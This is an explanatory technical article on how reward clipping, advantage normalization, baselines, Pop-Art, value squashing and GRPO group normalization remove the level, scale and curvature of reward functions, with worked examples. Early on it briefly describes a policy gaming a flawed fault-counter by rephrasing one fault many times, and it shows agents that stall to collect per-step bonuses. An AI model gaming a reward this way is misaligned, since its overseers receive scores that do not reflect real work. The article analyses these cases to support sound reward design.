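# How reward clipping, normalization and group baselines remove the absolute shape of a reward function

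## What a reward's shape is, and how a reward becomes an update

Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores. The model acts, a reward function assigns the outcome a number called the reward, and an optimizer adjusts the model's weights to make high-reward behaviour more probable. Researchers developed much of the method on games and simulated robots, and companies now also use it in the late stages of training language models. The model being trained is called the *policy*. It assigns a probability to each possible action, or to each possible response to a prompt. A *rollout* is one sampled attempt by the policy, such as one answer to a prompt or one episode of a game.

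A reward function determines which outcomes score better than others and by how much. As outcomes improve, reward can rise in a straight line, level off, or stop at a cap. It can also drop steeply for a few outcomes that must never happen. This dependence of reward on outcome is the *reward shape*. (The similar term "reward shaping" usually means adding extra rewards to speed up learning.) Training code seldom passes the raw reward to the optimizer. Depending on the algorithm, the code may clip the reward, subtract a reference value from it, or divide it by a standard deviation, and each step can remove part of the shape.

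### Two rewards that level off

Suppose that a language model reviews pieces of code, and an automatic checker counts $x$, the number of real faults that a review names. The designer could use the count itself as the reward. A *satiating reward* instead has increments that shrink as more of the rewarded thing comes in. A simple one is

$$u(x) = 1 - \exp(-x).$$

A cruder option is to let the reward grow linearly and then stop it:

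$$c(x) = \min(x, 3)/3.$$

This second function has a *hard cap*, a point beyond which reward is exactly constant, whereas the curve $u$ approaches its limit of 1 but never reaches it.

| Faults found, $x$ | Satiating reward $u(x)$ | Added by the last fault | Capped reward $c(x)$ | Added by the last fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 | – |
| 1 | 0.632 | 0.632 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 0.865 | 0.233 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
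| 3 | 0.950 | 0.086 | 1 | 0.333 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.031 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.012 | 1 | 0 |

Under $u$, each further fault adds about 37 percent of what the previous one added. Five faults score only 0.012 more than four, but $u$ still puts all outcomes in the same order as the raw count. The capped reward loses the order among three, four and forty faults because they all score 1.

A raw count rewards the forty-first fault as much as the first, which is an odd incentive if the programmer needed a short list. A reward that levels off adds almost nothing for going to extremes. It also limits what a policy can gain from a flawed score. If the checker counts a fault again each time the review rephrases it, one fault worded ten ways raises the raw count from 1 to 10, but raises $u$ only from 0.632 to 1.000. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, describes the general assumption that gaming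 a signal should not be worthwhile if the signal can yield at most a fixed amount, and reports experiments in which the assumption failed. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) recommends bounded rewards that rise fast and then saturate.

The shape of $u$ also affects whether a gamble earns more than a reliable result. Suppose one style of review finds two faults every time, and another finds ten half the time and none otherwise. The gamble has the higher average count, 5 against 2, but the reliable style has the higher average under $u$, 0.865 against 0.500. Economists call a utility function that bends this way (a concave one) risk-averse, and some proposals for AI safety aim to make AI systems risk-averse in the same way.

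*Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) takes its reward shape from economics, so that very low scores count for more and further gains on an already satisfactory score count for less. With the paper's settings for a harmlessness reward $r$, a positive $r$ becomes $\ln(1+r)$ and a negative $r$ becomes $2r$. A rise from 3 to 4 then adds about 0.22, while a fall from 0 to −1 subtracts 2. The increments shrink as $r$ rises, but the logarithm has no upper limit, so this curve is unbounded, unlike $u$.

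### Level, scale, curvature and stakes

A processing step can leave one property of a reward intact and destroy another, so it pays to keep four of them apart.

The *level* of a reward is where its zero lies. Under $u$ a review that finds nothing scores 0, and subtracting 0.5 from every reward would make it score −0.5. *Scale* is the size of the differences, so multiplying $u$ by 100 makes the first fault worth 63 instead of 0.63. *Curvature* covers shrinking increments and caps, and is measured by ratios between gaps. Under $u$ the step from one fault to two is 0.37 times the step from none to one. Under $c$ that ratio is 1, but the ratio between successive steps drops to 0 at the cap, because a fourth fault adds nothing. *Stakes* are how much more one situation matters than another. A designer who thinks that payment software matters ten times as much as a hobby script can multiply every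 reward on payment-software prompts by ten. The gaps on those prompts are then ten times as large as the gaps on the others, and only that ratio records the designer's judgement.

An *affine change* multiplies a reward by a positive constant and adds a constant. It alters the reward's level and scale but preserves its curvature and stakes, provided that the same change applies in every situation. If each prompt gets its own affine change, the stakes can vanish even though the curvature within each prompt is preserved.

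When a task has one answer and one reward, the reward's level hardly matters, because adding the same constant to every answer's score cannot make a different answer the best. But the level matters in a game whose length depends on the player. A bonus of 0.1 on every step gives an agent 10 points for stalling through a hundred steps, and stalling may then beat winning quickly.

### From a reward to a weight change

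A policy with a single weight $\theta$ chooses between a terse and a thorough review. It picks the thorough one with probability $1/(1+\exp(-\theta))$, which is one half when $\theta = 0$. In one rollout, it samples a thorough review that names two faults, so the reward is $u(2) = 0.865$. The *return* is the sum of the rewards from a given step to the end of the rollout. This rollout has only one reward, so its return is also 0.865. The code then subtracts a *baseline*, a reference value for the reward or return. If the baseline is the average reward of recent reviews, say 0.700, the difference is $0.865 - 0.700 = 0.165$. This difference is the *advantage*, which measures how much better the rollout did than the baseline.

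The advantage then multiplies the gradient, which is the rate at which the log-probability of the sampled choice rises with $\theta$. That rate is 0.5 here, so with a learning rate of 0.1, $\theta$ moves by 0.1 × 0.165 × 0.5 = 0.00825, and the probability of a thorough review goes from 0.500 to 0.502. With the same reward function but no baseline, $\theta$ would have moved about five times as far. With the same reward function and baseline, but with the advantage divided by a standard deviation of 0.05, it would have moved twenty times as far.

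For a policy with many weights and many steps, the *policy gradient* is

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right].$$

Here $\theta$ is the policy's weights, $J(\theta)$ is its average return, and $\nabla_\theta$ is the list of rates of change with respect to each weight. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over rollouts sampled from the policy, which the code estimates from a finite batch. At step $t$, $s_t$ is the situation (for a language model, the prompt and the text so far), $a_t$ is the action taken (the next token, a word or piece of a word), and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability the policy gave that action. The advantage $A_t$ makes the action more probable if it is positive, makes it less probable if it is negative, and has no effect if it is zero.

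The return used to compute $A_t$ is $G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. A value below 1 makes later rewards count for less. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that language-model training normally sets $\gamma$ to 1 because the response is scored as a whole.

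The formula comes from differentiating the average return, which is a sum over all possible rollouts of probability times return. Since $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$, the gradient is also an average over sampled rollouts, with each return multiplying the gradient of the rollout's log-probability. The environment's terms in that log-probability do not depend on $\theta$, so their gradient is zero. This gives the formula with the plain return in place of $A_t$. Subtracting a baseline from the return leaves the average gradient unchanged as long as the baseline does not depend on the sampled action, and it can make the estimate much less noisy.

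This update contains no derivative of the reward. Bista (2026) stresses in *Reinforcement Learning* that the return is a sampled scalar weight and that the optimizer differentiates only the log-probabilities. The flattening slope of a satiating $u$ therefore does not itself slow the optimizer. Shrinking increments can affect training only through the rewards that sampled rollouts receive, after any clipping or normalization.

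*DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, calls the multiplier on the log-probability gradient the *gradient coefficient*. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) uses it to compare dozens of methods. In REINFORCE without a baseline, the simplest policy-gradient method, the coefficient for a language model is the reward itself, with its full shape. Other methods process the reward before it becomes the coefficient.

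### Where three algorithms process the reward

Deep Q-learning trains a network to estimate $Q(s,a)$, the return to expect after taking action $a$ in situation $s$, instead of using the policy gradient. The agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. Training pulls each estimate toward a target, $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next situation $s'$. Any processing of the reward therefore happens before the target is computed. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih et al., 2013) trained on seven video games with very different scoring, setting every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1. Its update rule has no baseline and does not divide by a standard deviation.

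PPO (proximal policy optimization) computes its updates from the advantage. It usually trains a *critic*, a second network that predicts future reward, and uses the prediction as the baseline. Many implementations then subtract the mean advantage over a batch and divide by the standard deviation, a step that is not in the advantage formulas of *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017). Bista warns that this normalization can hide problems with the scale of the rewards. PPO also clips the ratio of an action's new probability to its old probability, which with a typical setting removes the incentive to push that ratio outside the range 0.8 to 1.2. This clipping does not change the reward, unlike the clipping used by Mnih and colleagues.

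GRPO (group relative policy optimization) drops the critic. For each prompt it samples a *group* of $G$ rollouts, 64 in the original experiments, and computes

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s},$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, and $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token of that response gets the same $A_i$. The numerator supplies the baseline, and the denominator is *standard-deviation division*, here over a group where PPO code does it over a batch. If all the rollouts in a group receive the same reward, the group is a *zero-variance group*: every advantage is zero and the prompt teaches nothing through its reward. The capped reward $c$ produces such a group whenever all the reviews find three faults or more. Under $u$ the group would need identical counts.

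Training runs based on the same algorithm can differ in which of these steps they include. Wang and colleagues describe two language models whose developers started from GRPO and changed the denominator. OLMo 3 does not divide by a standard deviation, while Magistral subtracts the group mean but normalizes over a larger batch.

Language-model training often adds a *KL penalty*, weighted by a coefficient $\beta$, that penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference model. PPO implementations usually subtract this penalty from the reward before computing the advantage. GRPO puts it in the loss as a separate term, so dividing by the group's standard deviation rescales the reward but not the penalty.

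### The claim that only the ranking gets through

Together, these operations suggest that largely only the ranking of outcomes reaches the gradient, whatever the shape of the reward function. Such an update carries a *rank-only signal*, meaning that it depends on which outcome scored higher but not on how much higher. If this held everywhere, training on the satiating curve $u(x)$ would be the same as training on the raw count $x$, because both put every outcome in the same order. A hard cap would still have an effect, because it creates ties and so changes the ranking.

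Whether the claim holds depends on the operation. In an example with two prompts and two sampled reviews for each, the reviews find no faults and one fault on the first prompt, and four and five on the second. Under $u$, the reward gaps are 0.632 and 0.012, a ratio of about 55 to 1. Subtracting each pair's mean gives advantages of ±0.316 and ±0.006, which preserves the ratio. Dividing by each pair's standard deviation then turns them all into ±1, which is a rank-only signal in the strict sense. The rule of Mnih and colleagues gives the first prompt's reviews rewards of 0 and 1, but it gives both of the second prompt's reviews a reward of 1, so even their ranking is lost. The strict result for pairs doesn't extend to groups with three different rewards, because dividing by a single number doesn't change the ratio between two gaps, so the advantages still reflect the curvature among those three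 outcomes.

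## Checking reward clipping in deep Q-learning

Reward clipping comes from two papers on DQN (the deep Q-network, the best-known form of deep Q-learning), and their rules differ slightly. In 2013 Mnih and colleagues kept only the sign of each reward. Two years later Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, cut off only the part of a reward beyond 1 or −1:

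$$\text{clip}(r) = \max(-1, \min(1, r)).$$

Atari scores change by whole points, so the sign rule and the 2015 rule give the same result on those games. They differ on a fractional reward such as 0.5, which the sign rule turns into 1 and the 2015 rule leaves unchanged. A written description can fit either rule, so anyone with fractional rewards has to check the code. For example, *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) gives its clipped Atari rewards as −1, 0 and +1, which either rule would produce.

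Mnih and colleagues clipped rewards so that they could use a single learning rate for every game. They trained a separate network for each game, 49 of them by 2015. A point in Pong is worth 1, while a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can be worth 1600. Q-learning updates grow with the size of the error, so a learning rate that suits Pong is far too large for Ms. Pac-Man. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt et al., 2016) shows that doubling the targets quadruples the updates to the lower layers of a deep network, because the errors and the last layer's weights both double. Mnih and colleagues warned in both DQN papers that clipping could hurt performance, since the agent can no longer tell large rewards from small ones.

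### Where the clipped reward enters the target

With clipping, the Q-learning target becomes

$$y = \text{clip}(r) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'; \theta^-),$$

where $\theta^-$ is an older copy of the network's weights. The update is proportional to the error, $y - Q(s,a)$.

In that error, $Q(s,a)$ is the estimate being trained, not a baseline, although the error resembles an advantage. Once the error averages zero, the estimate includes the full level of the target. An incentive to stall, such as the small bonus per step in the previous section, therefore remains after clipping.

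Clipping applies to each step's reward before the rewards are summed, so it does not itself limit how many rewards an agent can collect. An agent that earned a clipped reward of 1 on every step of an endless episode would reach a value of 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$. Clipping preserves the sign, timing and frequency of rewards. Only the 2015 rule preserves magnitudes below 1, and neither rule preserves magnitudes above 1.

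In 2015 Mnih and colleagues also clipped the error to between −1 and 1 for stability, which is easy to forget when turning off reward clipping. Error clipping only slows learning if the target is always the same, but it changes where the estimate settles if the target varies by chance. Suppose an action ends the episode with a reward of 0 in 99 cases out of 100 and a penalty of −100 in the other, so the average is −1. With error clipping, the rare error counts as −1 instead of about −100, and the estimate settles at −0.0101. Clipping the reward instead would have given −0.01. Turning off reward clipping to preserve a large penalty therefore gains almost nothing if the penalty is rare and error clipping stays on.

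### Counting rewards instead of adding them

| Rewards, in order | Raw total | Sign rule (2013) | Clip at ±1 (2015) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 100, 50, 25 | 175 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 1.75 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0.5, 0.25 |

Before clipping, one reward of 100 is worth 20 times as much as five rewards of 1 combined. Clipping reduces the 100 to 1, so the five rewards are then worth five times as much as the single one. Discounting barely matters here, since five rewards of 1 on successive steps are still worth 4.9 at $\gamma = 0.99$. Clipping can therefore reverse the ranking of two sequences in DQN, so the claim that the ranking of outcomes is always preserved is false for DQN.

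Both rules turn the satiating series 100, 50, 25 into 1, 1, 1, so the third item is worth as much as the first and the satiation is lost. If the same series is rescaled to 1, 0.5, 0.25, the 2015 rule leaves it unchanged, with each item still worth half the one before, but the sign rule still turns it into 1, 1, 1.

Clipping has the opposite effect when the whole reward arrives at once. The code reviewer from the previous section might receive the raw count of faults $x$ as a single reward at the end. The 2015 rule turns that reward into $\min(x, 1)$, a hard cap at the first fault. If the environment instead gives a reward of 1 for each fault when the reviewer names it, the rule changes nothing. Clipping can thus remove satiation from one reward function and add it to another, depending on when the rewards arrive.

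Clipping shrinks large penalties in the same way. If a forbidden move gives a reward of −100 but lets the agent collect two later rewards of +1, the rewards sum to −98 before clipping and +1 after.

*Preserving Outputs Precisely while Adaptively Rescaling Targets* (van Hasselt and Hessel, 2018) describes the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, where a pellet is worth 10 points and a ghost between 200 and 1600. The agent trained with clipped rewards ate pellets and never chased ghosts. *Observe and Look Further* (Pohlen, Piot and colleagues, 2018) uses the example of a one-throw version of Bowling, where any policy that knocks over at least one pin is optimal if rewards are clipped.

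### Pop-Art: rescaling the targets and undoing it

van Hasselt and colleagues wanted updates of a manageable size without a change to the reward. Their method, Pop-Art, keeps a running mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the targets. The network predicts a normalized value $n$ and learns from the error $(y - \mu)/\sigma - n$. Whenever the code needs the real value, it computes $\sigma n + \mu$.

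By itself this would cause trouble, since every change in $\mu$ or $\sigma$ would shift all of the network's predictions at once, including the good ones. Pop-Art therefore adjusts the last layer's weights $w$ and bias $b$ at the same moment:

$$w' = \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,w, \qquad b' = \frac{\sigma b + \mu - \mu'}{\sigma'}.$$

If $\mu = 0$, $\sigma = 1$ and the network outputs 3, the value is 3. If the statistics then change to $\mu' = 2$ and $\sigma' = 10$, the adjusted layer outputs 0.1, and the value is still 10 × 0.1 + 2 = 3.

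GRPO also subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation, but it never undoes this normalization. Pop-Art undoes it before a value enters the next target, so the learned values keep the level, scale and curvature of the reward, and only the size of the learning steps changes.

Van Hasselt and colleagues compared three versions of Double DQN, a variant in which one copy of the network picks the next action and another estimates its value, on 57 Atari games. One version clipped rewards and errors, one used Pop-Art instead, and one used neither. They recorded the median gradient size for each game. With neither method, 95 percent of these medians spanned more than six orders of magnitude, too wide a range for one learning rate to suit every game. Clipping reduced the span to almost four orders of magnitude, and Pop-Art reduced it to less than two, roughly from 1 to 20. Clipping evens out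 gradient sizes less than is often assumed, because games also differ in how often they give rewards.

Pop-Art did at least as well as clipping on 32 of the 57 games. The median difference in human-normalized score was only +0.4 percent, but individual games moved a great deal:

| Game | Score with clipping | Score with Pop-Art |
|---|---|---|
| Centipede | 5,409 | 49,066 |
| Gopher | 14,841 | 56,218 |
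| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,711 | 4,964 |
| Bowling | 68 | 102 |
| Time Pilot | 8,339 | 4,870 |
| Video Pinball | 309,942 | 56,287 |
| Star Gunner | 60,142 | 589 |

In Ms. Pac-Man, the Pop-Art agent learned to hunt ghosts. In Time Pilot, it learned to quickly shoot the mothership, which is worth many points and moves the game to the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and fired at anything that moved, and this safer strategy scored higher over a whole game. Van Hasselt and colleagues partly attribute this to the discount factor of 0.99, which makes both agents optimize only the next dozen or so seconds. The Pop-Art agent scored lower even though it was responding to the unclipped rewards, so a game score is poor evidence of whether the shape of the reward function influenced what an agent learned.

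Pop-Art can still remove intended differences in reward size between tasks. In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018) trained one agent on all 57 Atari games and gave each game its own $\mu$ and $\sigma$, so that every game would have a similar influence on the updates. That makes sense for Atari because each game's point scale is arbitrary, but it would also cancel a designer's decision to make one task count ten times as much as another.

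### Squashing the value instead of the reward

Pohlen and colleagues left the rewards alone and compressed the values, using the function

$$h(z) = \text{sign}(z)\left(\sqrt{|z|+1} - 1\right) + \varepsilon z, \qquad \varepsilon = 0.01.$$

The network stores squashed values, and the target becomes

$$y = h\!\left(r + \gamma\, h^{-1}\!\left(\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right)\right).$$

The code unsquashes the next value, adds the raw reward and squashes the sum. Squashing turns a return of 100 into 10.05 and a return of 5 into 1.50. The larger return stays larger, but the ratio between them shrinks from 20 to less than 7.

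If nothing in the task is random, this leaves the best actions unchanged. Pohlen and colleagues proved that the values then converge to $h(Q^*)$, where $Q^*$ is the true optimal value. Since $h$ is strictly increasing, the action with the highest $Q^*$ also has the highest $h(Q^*)$. Applying $h^{-1}$ to these values recovers all of the reward's shape.

The guarantee fails when outcomes are random, because the network then averages squashed returns. An even chance of 100 or nothing has an average return of 50, which is better than a sure 40, but its squashed value is 5.02, against 5.80 for the sure return. The transform makes each additional unit of gain count for less, which the designer never specified. It does the same to losses, which makes the agent favor risk. A 1 percent risk of losing 1,000 is an average loss of 10, yet its squashed value is −0.41, against −0.75 for a sure loss of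 2, so the agent would take the risk. For a designer who relies on huge penalties to prevent rare disasters, this seems a more serious distortion than the caution about gains.

For tasks with randomness, the convergence proof by Pohlen and colleagues requires a discount factor below about 0.02 at their value of $\varepsilon$, whereas they trained at 0.999. In *General non-linear Bellman equations*, van Hasselt, Quan and colleagues (2019) showed that many updates of this kind still converge, but convergence doesn't guarantee that the resulting values rank actions by raw return.

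An agent that combined the squashing with human demonstrations and other changes beat an average human on 40 of 42 games. When Pohlen and colleagues replaced the squashing with Pop-Art, results were significantly worse. They suspected that their set-up was the cause, because the demonstrations put highly rewarding states into the training batches from the beginning, before Pop-Art's running statistics had time to adapt.

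### When the shape is intact but hard to learn from

A network can learn little about part of the reward even when its target contains all of it. *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (Dann and Thangarajah, 2021) introduced a game called Ponglantis, which begins as Pong and switches to Atlantis once the player has scored 10 points. Rewards in Atlantis are about 1,000 times larger. An agent using Pop-Art made no meaningful progress past the Pong phase, probably because the first Atlantis rewards inflated $\sigma$, and dividing by it shrank the learning signal from Pong to almost nothing. An agent with squashed values got somewhat further. Both agents essentially failed in a version of Pong whose rewards doubled with every point scored.

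Spectral DQN avoids the loss of scale from clipping by splitting each reward into parts no larger than 1 in magnitude. For example, a reward of 6.5 becomes 1, 1 and 0.875, with weights 1, 2 and 4. The network learns a separate return for each part, and the weighted sum of these returns restores the original scale, up to a maximum the designer sets.

Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues (2021), in *Return-based Scaling*, chose to rescale the error and leave the target alone. They divide each error by $\sigma$, where

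$$\sigma^2 = \text{Var}[R] + \text{Var}[\gamma]\,\mathbb{E}[G^2].$$

$R$ stands for the rewards and $G$ for the returns. The discount $\gamma$ has a variance because it drops to zero when an episode ends. Dividing an error by a positive number doesn't change the values at which it averages zero, so those values keep their original level, scale and curvature.

Return-based scaling uses statistics that cover all the data seen so far, so they change slowly. This helped on Asterix, where the score counter resets at one million and the agent receives a reward of −1,000,000. Pop-Art's faster statistics jumped and its performance collapsed repeatedly, while return-based scaling stayed stable. Return-based scaling made no meaningful difference to overall scores for an agent with one value output, but the gain was large for an agent with ten outputs, covering five discount factors with and without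 reward clipping.

### Why clipping often scored well

In these comparisons, Schaul and colleagues found that clipping gave a significantly higher mean score than the other scaling methods. They explain that many Atari games suit an agent that collects as many rewards as possible, whatever their size. They also note that clipping makes games like Bowling and Skiing impossible to solve.

The experiment with one agent on all 57 games separates the benefit of counting rewards from the benefit of keeping updates small. Without Pop-Art, the agent's median score was 59.7 percent of human level with clipped rewards and 0.3 percent with raw ones. With Pop-Art, it scored 110.7 percent with clipped rewards and 107.0 percent with raw ones, so clipping added very little once Pop-Art had dealt with scale.

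*On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues, 2019) reports a different result for agents trained on one game at a time. Clipping did significantly better than Pop-Art in aggregate, which suggests that counting rewards is itself a useful heuristic on Atari. But on some games, such as Centipede, the clipped agent got stuck in poor policies and Pop-Art scored much higher. The paper also reports that an agent with Pop-Art and other adaptive parts transferred better to 28 simulated control tasks than one with the usual Atari heuristics. This is weak evidence against clipping, because rewards in those tasks already lie between 0 and 1, so clipping would not have changed them.

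The defence of clipping is good for Atari, but it depends on game designers having awarded points for progress toward good play. It doesn't justify clipping a reward whose magnitudes someone chose deliberately.

### What recent agents do

Those experiments date from 2013 to 2021, and newer agents have long since outperformed the ones they tested, but clipping and squashing are both still used. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* trains on clipped Atari rewards and reports raw scores. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) points out that clipping gives rewards of 1 and 1,000 the same value even when they come from very different game states, so the agent only partly observes its own reward.

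By 2021, squashing had become the dominant way to learn from unclipped Atari rewards, according to Dann and Thangarajah. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) uses the same function with $\varepsilon = 0.001$. The agent's network predicts a probability for each of 601 points between −300 and 300 on the squashed scale, and the code clips any target outside that range. The limit of 300 corresponds to a raw return of about 58,700, so this agent has a hard cap, but it is very high and applies to the return rather than to individual rewards.

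HL-Gauss, one of the methods in *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026), changes the loss function. It divides the range of possible values into bins and spreads each target over neighbouring bins with a bell curve. The network learns to predict this histogram, and the histogram's mean is the value estimate. The gradient at each output stays between −1 and 1 however large the raw error is. DQN's error clipping also bounds the gradient, but unlike HL-Gauss, it loses rare penalties. In the earlier example with a 1 percent chance of −100, the trained histogram places 1 percent of its weight near −100, so its mean is about −1.

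This works only if the bins extend to −100. A designer has to fix their range in advance, and wide ranges are hard to handle. *A Markov Decision Process for Variable Selection in Branch & Bound* (2025) applies HL-Gauss to an agent that helps solve optimization problems, and calls the setting challenging because its values span several orders of magnitude.

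## Checking baselines and advantage normalization in PPO

In a task with a single reward, the level of the reward has no effect on the average update, even without the baseline that PPO subtracts from every return.

### Why a baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged

Suppose that a baseline $b(s)$ depends on the situation $s$ but not on the action the policy samples there. It contributes $-b(s)$ to the average gradient, multiplied by the average of $\nabla_\theta \log p_a$, where $p_a$ is the probability of action $a$ in that situation. Each $\nabla_\theta \log p_a$ equals $\nabla_\theta p_a / p_a$, so weighting it by $p_a$ leaves $\nabla_\theta p_a$, and the average is

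$$\sum_a \nabla_\theta p_a = \nabla_\theta \sum_a p_a = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

The probabilities of all the actions always add up to 1, so their changes add up to 0. The same argument applies at every step of a longer episode. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou et al., 2023) lists three multipliers that give the same average gradient but different variance: the return of the whole rollout, the return from the current step onward, and that second return minus a baseline.

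Adding a constant $c$ to the reward of every response is the same as subtracting a baseline of $-c$, so the proof covers that too. Suppose the code reviewer from the first section is equally likely to write a terse review, which finds one fault and scores 0.632, or a thorough one, which finds two and scores 0.865. The average gradient is $0.25 \times (0.865 - 0.632) = 0.058$. If the designer adds 100 to both scores, the average gradient is still 0.058. Scoring a good review 1 and a bad one 0 therefore gives the same average gradient as scoring them 0 and −1.

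Adding 100 to every score without using a baseline changes the individual updates. A thorough review then contributes +50.4 and a terse one −50.3, and the code has to average many such numbers to recover 0.058. With the mean score as the baseline, each review contributes exactly 0.058.

### The exception: a constant on every step

The proof does not cover a constant added to every step's reward when the policy can affect episode length. With $\gamma = 1$, a constant $c$ per step adds $cT$ to the return of a $T$-step episode, so it adds $c\,\nabla_\theta \mathbb{E}[T]$ to the average gradient. That term is zero only if the policy cannot change the expected length.

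Suppose an agent can finish in one step for a reward of 1, or stall for 50 steps and get nothing. If both choices are equally likely, the baseline is 0.5 and the advantages are +0.5 for finishing and −0.5 for stalling. A bonus of 0.1 per step raises the returns to 1.1 and 5, and the baseline to 3.05. The advantages are now −1.95 for finishing and +1.95 for stalling. The baseline can't correct this reversal, because it subtracts the same number from both returns.

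Code that subtracts a mean from every reward changes the task if episodes vary in length, but subtracting a fixed number from every advantage doesn't change the average gradient. In language-model training with one score per response, adding a constant to the score is harmless, but adding a positive constant to every token's reward encourages longer responses.

### Baselines still change what a policy learns

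Each training run follows one sequence of samples rather than the average update, so the choice of baseline can affect where the run ends up. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) trained a policy to choose among three options worth 1, 0.7 and 0, using natural policy gradient, a variant that in this setting divides each update by the probability of the sampled option. They calculated the baseline that minimizes variance, then tested baselines 0.5 above and below it, which give the same variance as each other. With the lower baseline, the policy quickly settled on one option, sometimes the one worth 0.7. With the higher baseline, all 15 runs ended at the best option, though some took longer.

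A low baseline gives most sampled actions a positive advantage, so the update makes even poor actions more likely to be sampled again. Chung and colleagues call this committal behaviour. They tested two options worth 1 and 0 with the baseline fixed at −1. The advantages are then 2 and 1, the same as adding 1 to both rewards and using no baseline would give. Between 5 and 22 percent of runs got stuck on the worse option, with more failures at larger step sizes. So the level of a reward can affect which policy a run ends up with, even though it doesn't change the average gradient. PPO is most exposed to this early in training, before the critic has learned the level.

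*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that natural policy gradient reaches the best policy if the baseline is the policy's own expected reward and the learning rate is suitably controlled. The variance is unbounded with or without that baseline, so the benefit must come from less aggressive updates rather than from reduced variance, which is the usual explanation for baselines. None of these proofs is about PPO. Ordinary policy gradient is safer in theory, because Chung and colleagues prove that it converges in their two-option example, but in experiments it could still get stuck near the worse option.

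### What PPO code does to a reward

ICLR Blog Track's *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2022) documents OpenAI's reference code for PPO. For simulated robots, a reward passes through seven steps before it changes a weight:

| Step | Usual setting | What the step can remove |
|---|---|---|
| Divide rewards by a running standard deviation | One divisor for all rewards | Overall scale |
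| Clip the scaled rewards | −10 to 10 | Size beyond the limit |
| Subtract the critic's prediction | $\gamma = 0.99$, $\lambda = 0.95$ | Part of a delayed reward, if the critic is inaccurate |
| Normalize advantages | Separately for each minibatch | Shrinkage over time, and the size of rare extremes |
| Limit probability ratios | 0.8 to 1.2 | Size, for actions that reach the limit |
| Clip the gradient | Length of at most 0.5 | Size of large updates |
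| Rescale with Adam | $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$ | Lasting changes in scale |

Not every implementation includes every step. For Atari games, the same code replaces the first two steps with the sign rule used in DQN. It adds up the rewards from four consecutive frames before taking the sign, so two rewards in quick succession count as one.

### Scaling and clipping the rewards

The scaling step keeps a discounted running sum, $R_t = \gamma R_{t-1} + r_t$, and divides each reward by the standard deviation of all the sums so far. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) point out in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* that the code does not subtract the mean, so it does not add the per-step constant described above. Multiplying a reward function by 100 soon makes no difference to the scaled rewards. The scaling preserves curvature and stakes because it divides every reward at a given moment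 by the same number.

The divisor is calculated from the whole history of training, so it lags behind changes. Suppose the sums vary with a standard deviation of 10 for the first half of training and 0.1 for the second half, around the same average. The divisor falls only from 10 to about 7, so the later differences stay small after division.

Clipping then limits the scaled reward to ten standard deviations. With a divisor of 5, a penalty of −1,000 is scaled to −200 and then clipped to −10, the same result as a penalty of −50. An ICLR Blog Track post reports no clear evidence that clipping after scaling helps learning.

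There is better evidence for reward scaling itself. Engstrom and colleagues trained agents on two simulated walking tasks with every combination of four implementation details, tuning the learning rate for each. Reward scaling was one of three details that PPO needed to reach its highest scores. On the Walker2d task, full PPO scored 3,292 on average, against 2,735 for a version without any of the extra details, though that gap does not isolate the effect of scaling. The experiments measured the raw reward agents earned and did not test whether their behaviour reflected the curvature of the reward function.

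### The critic's baseline

PPO usually computes advantages by generalized advantage estimation, which combines the critic's errors at successive steps:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}.$$

Here $V(s)$ is the critic's prediction of the return from situation $s$, and $\lambda$ sets how much the estimate relies on observed rewards. When $\lambda = 1$, the sum reduces to the observed return minus $V(s_t)$, so the baseline proof applies no matter how inaccurate the critic is.

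With $\lambda$ below 1, the critic's predictions also replace part of the later rewards, so its errors can change the average gradient. At the usual settings of $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, an unexpected penalty 50 steps after an action enters that action's advantage at $(0.99 \times 0.95)^{50}$, or about 5 percent of its size. The rest of its effect has to come through the critic, after the critic has learned to predict the penalty.

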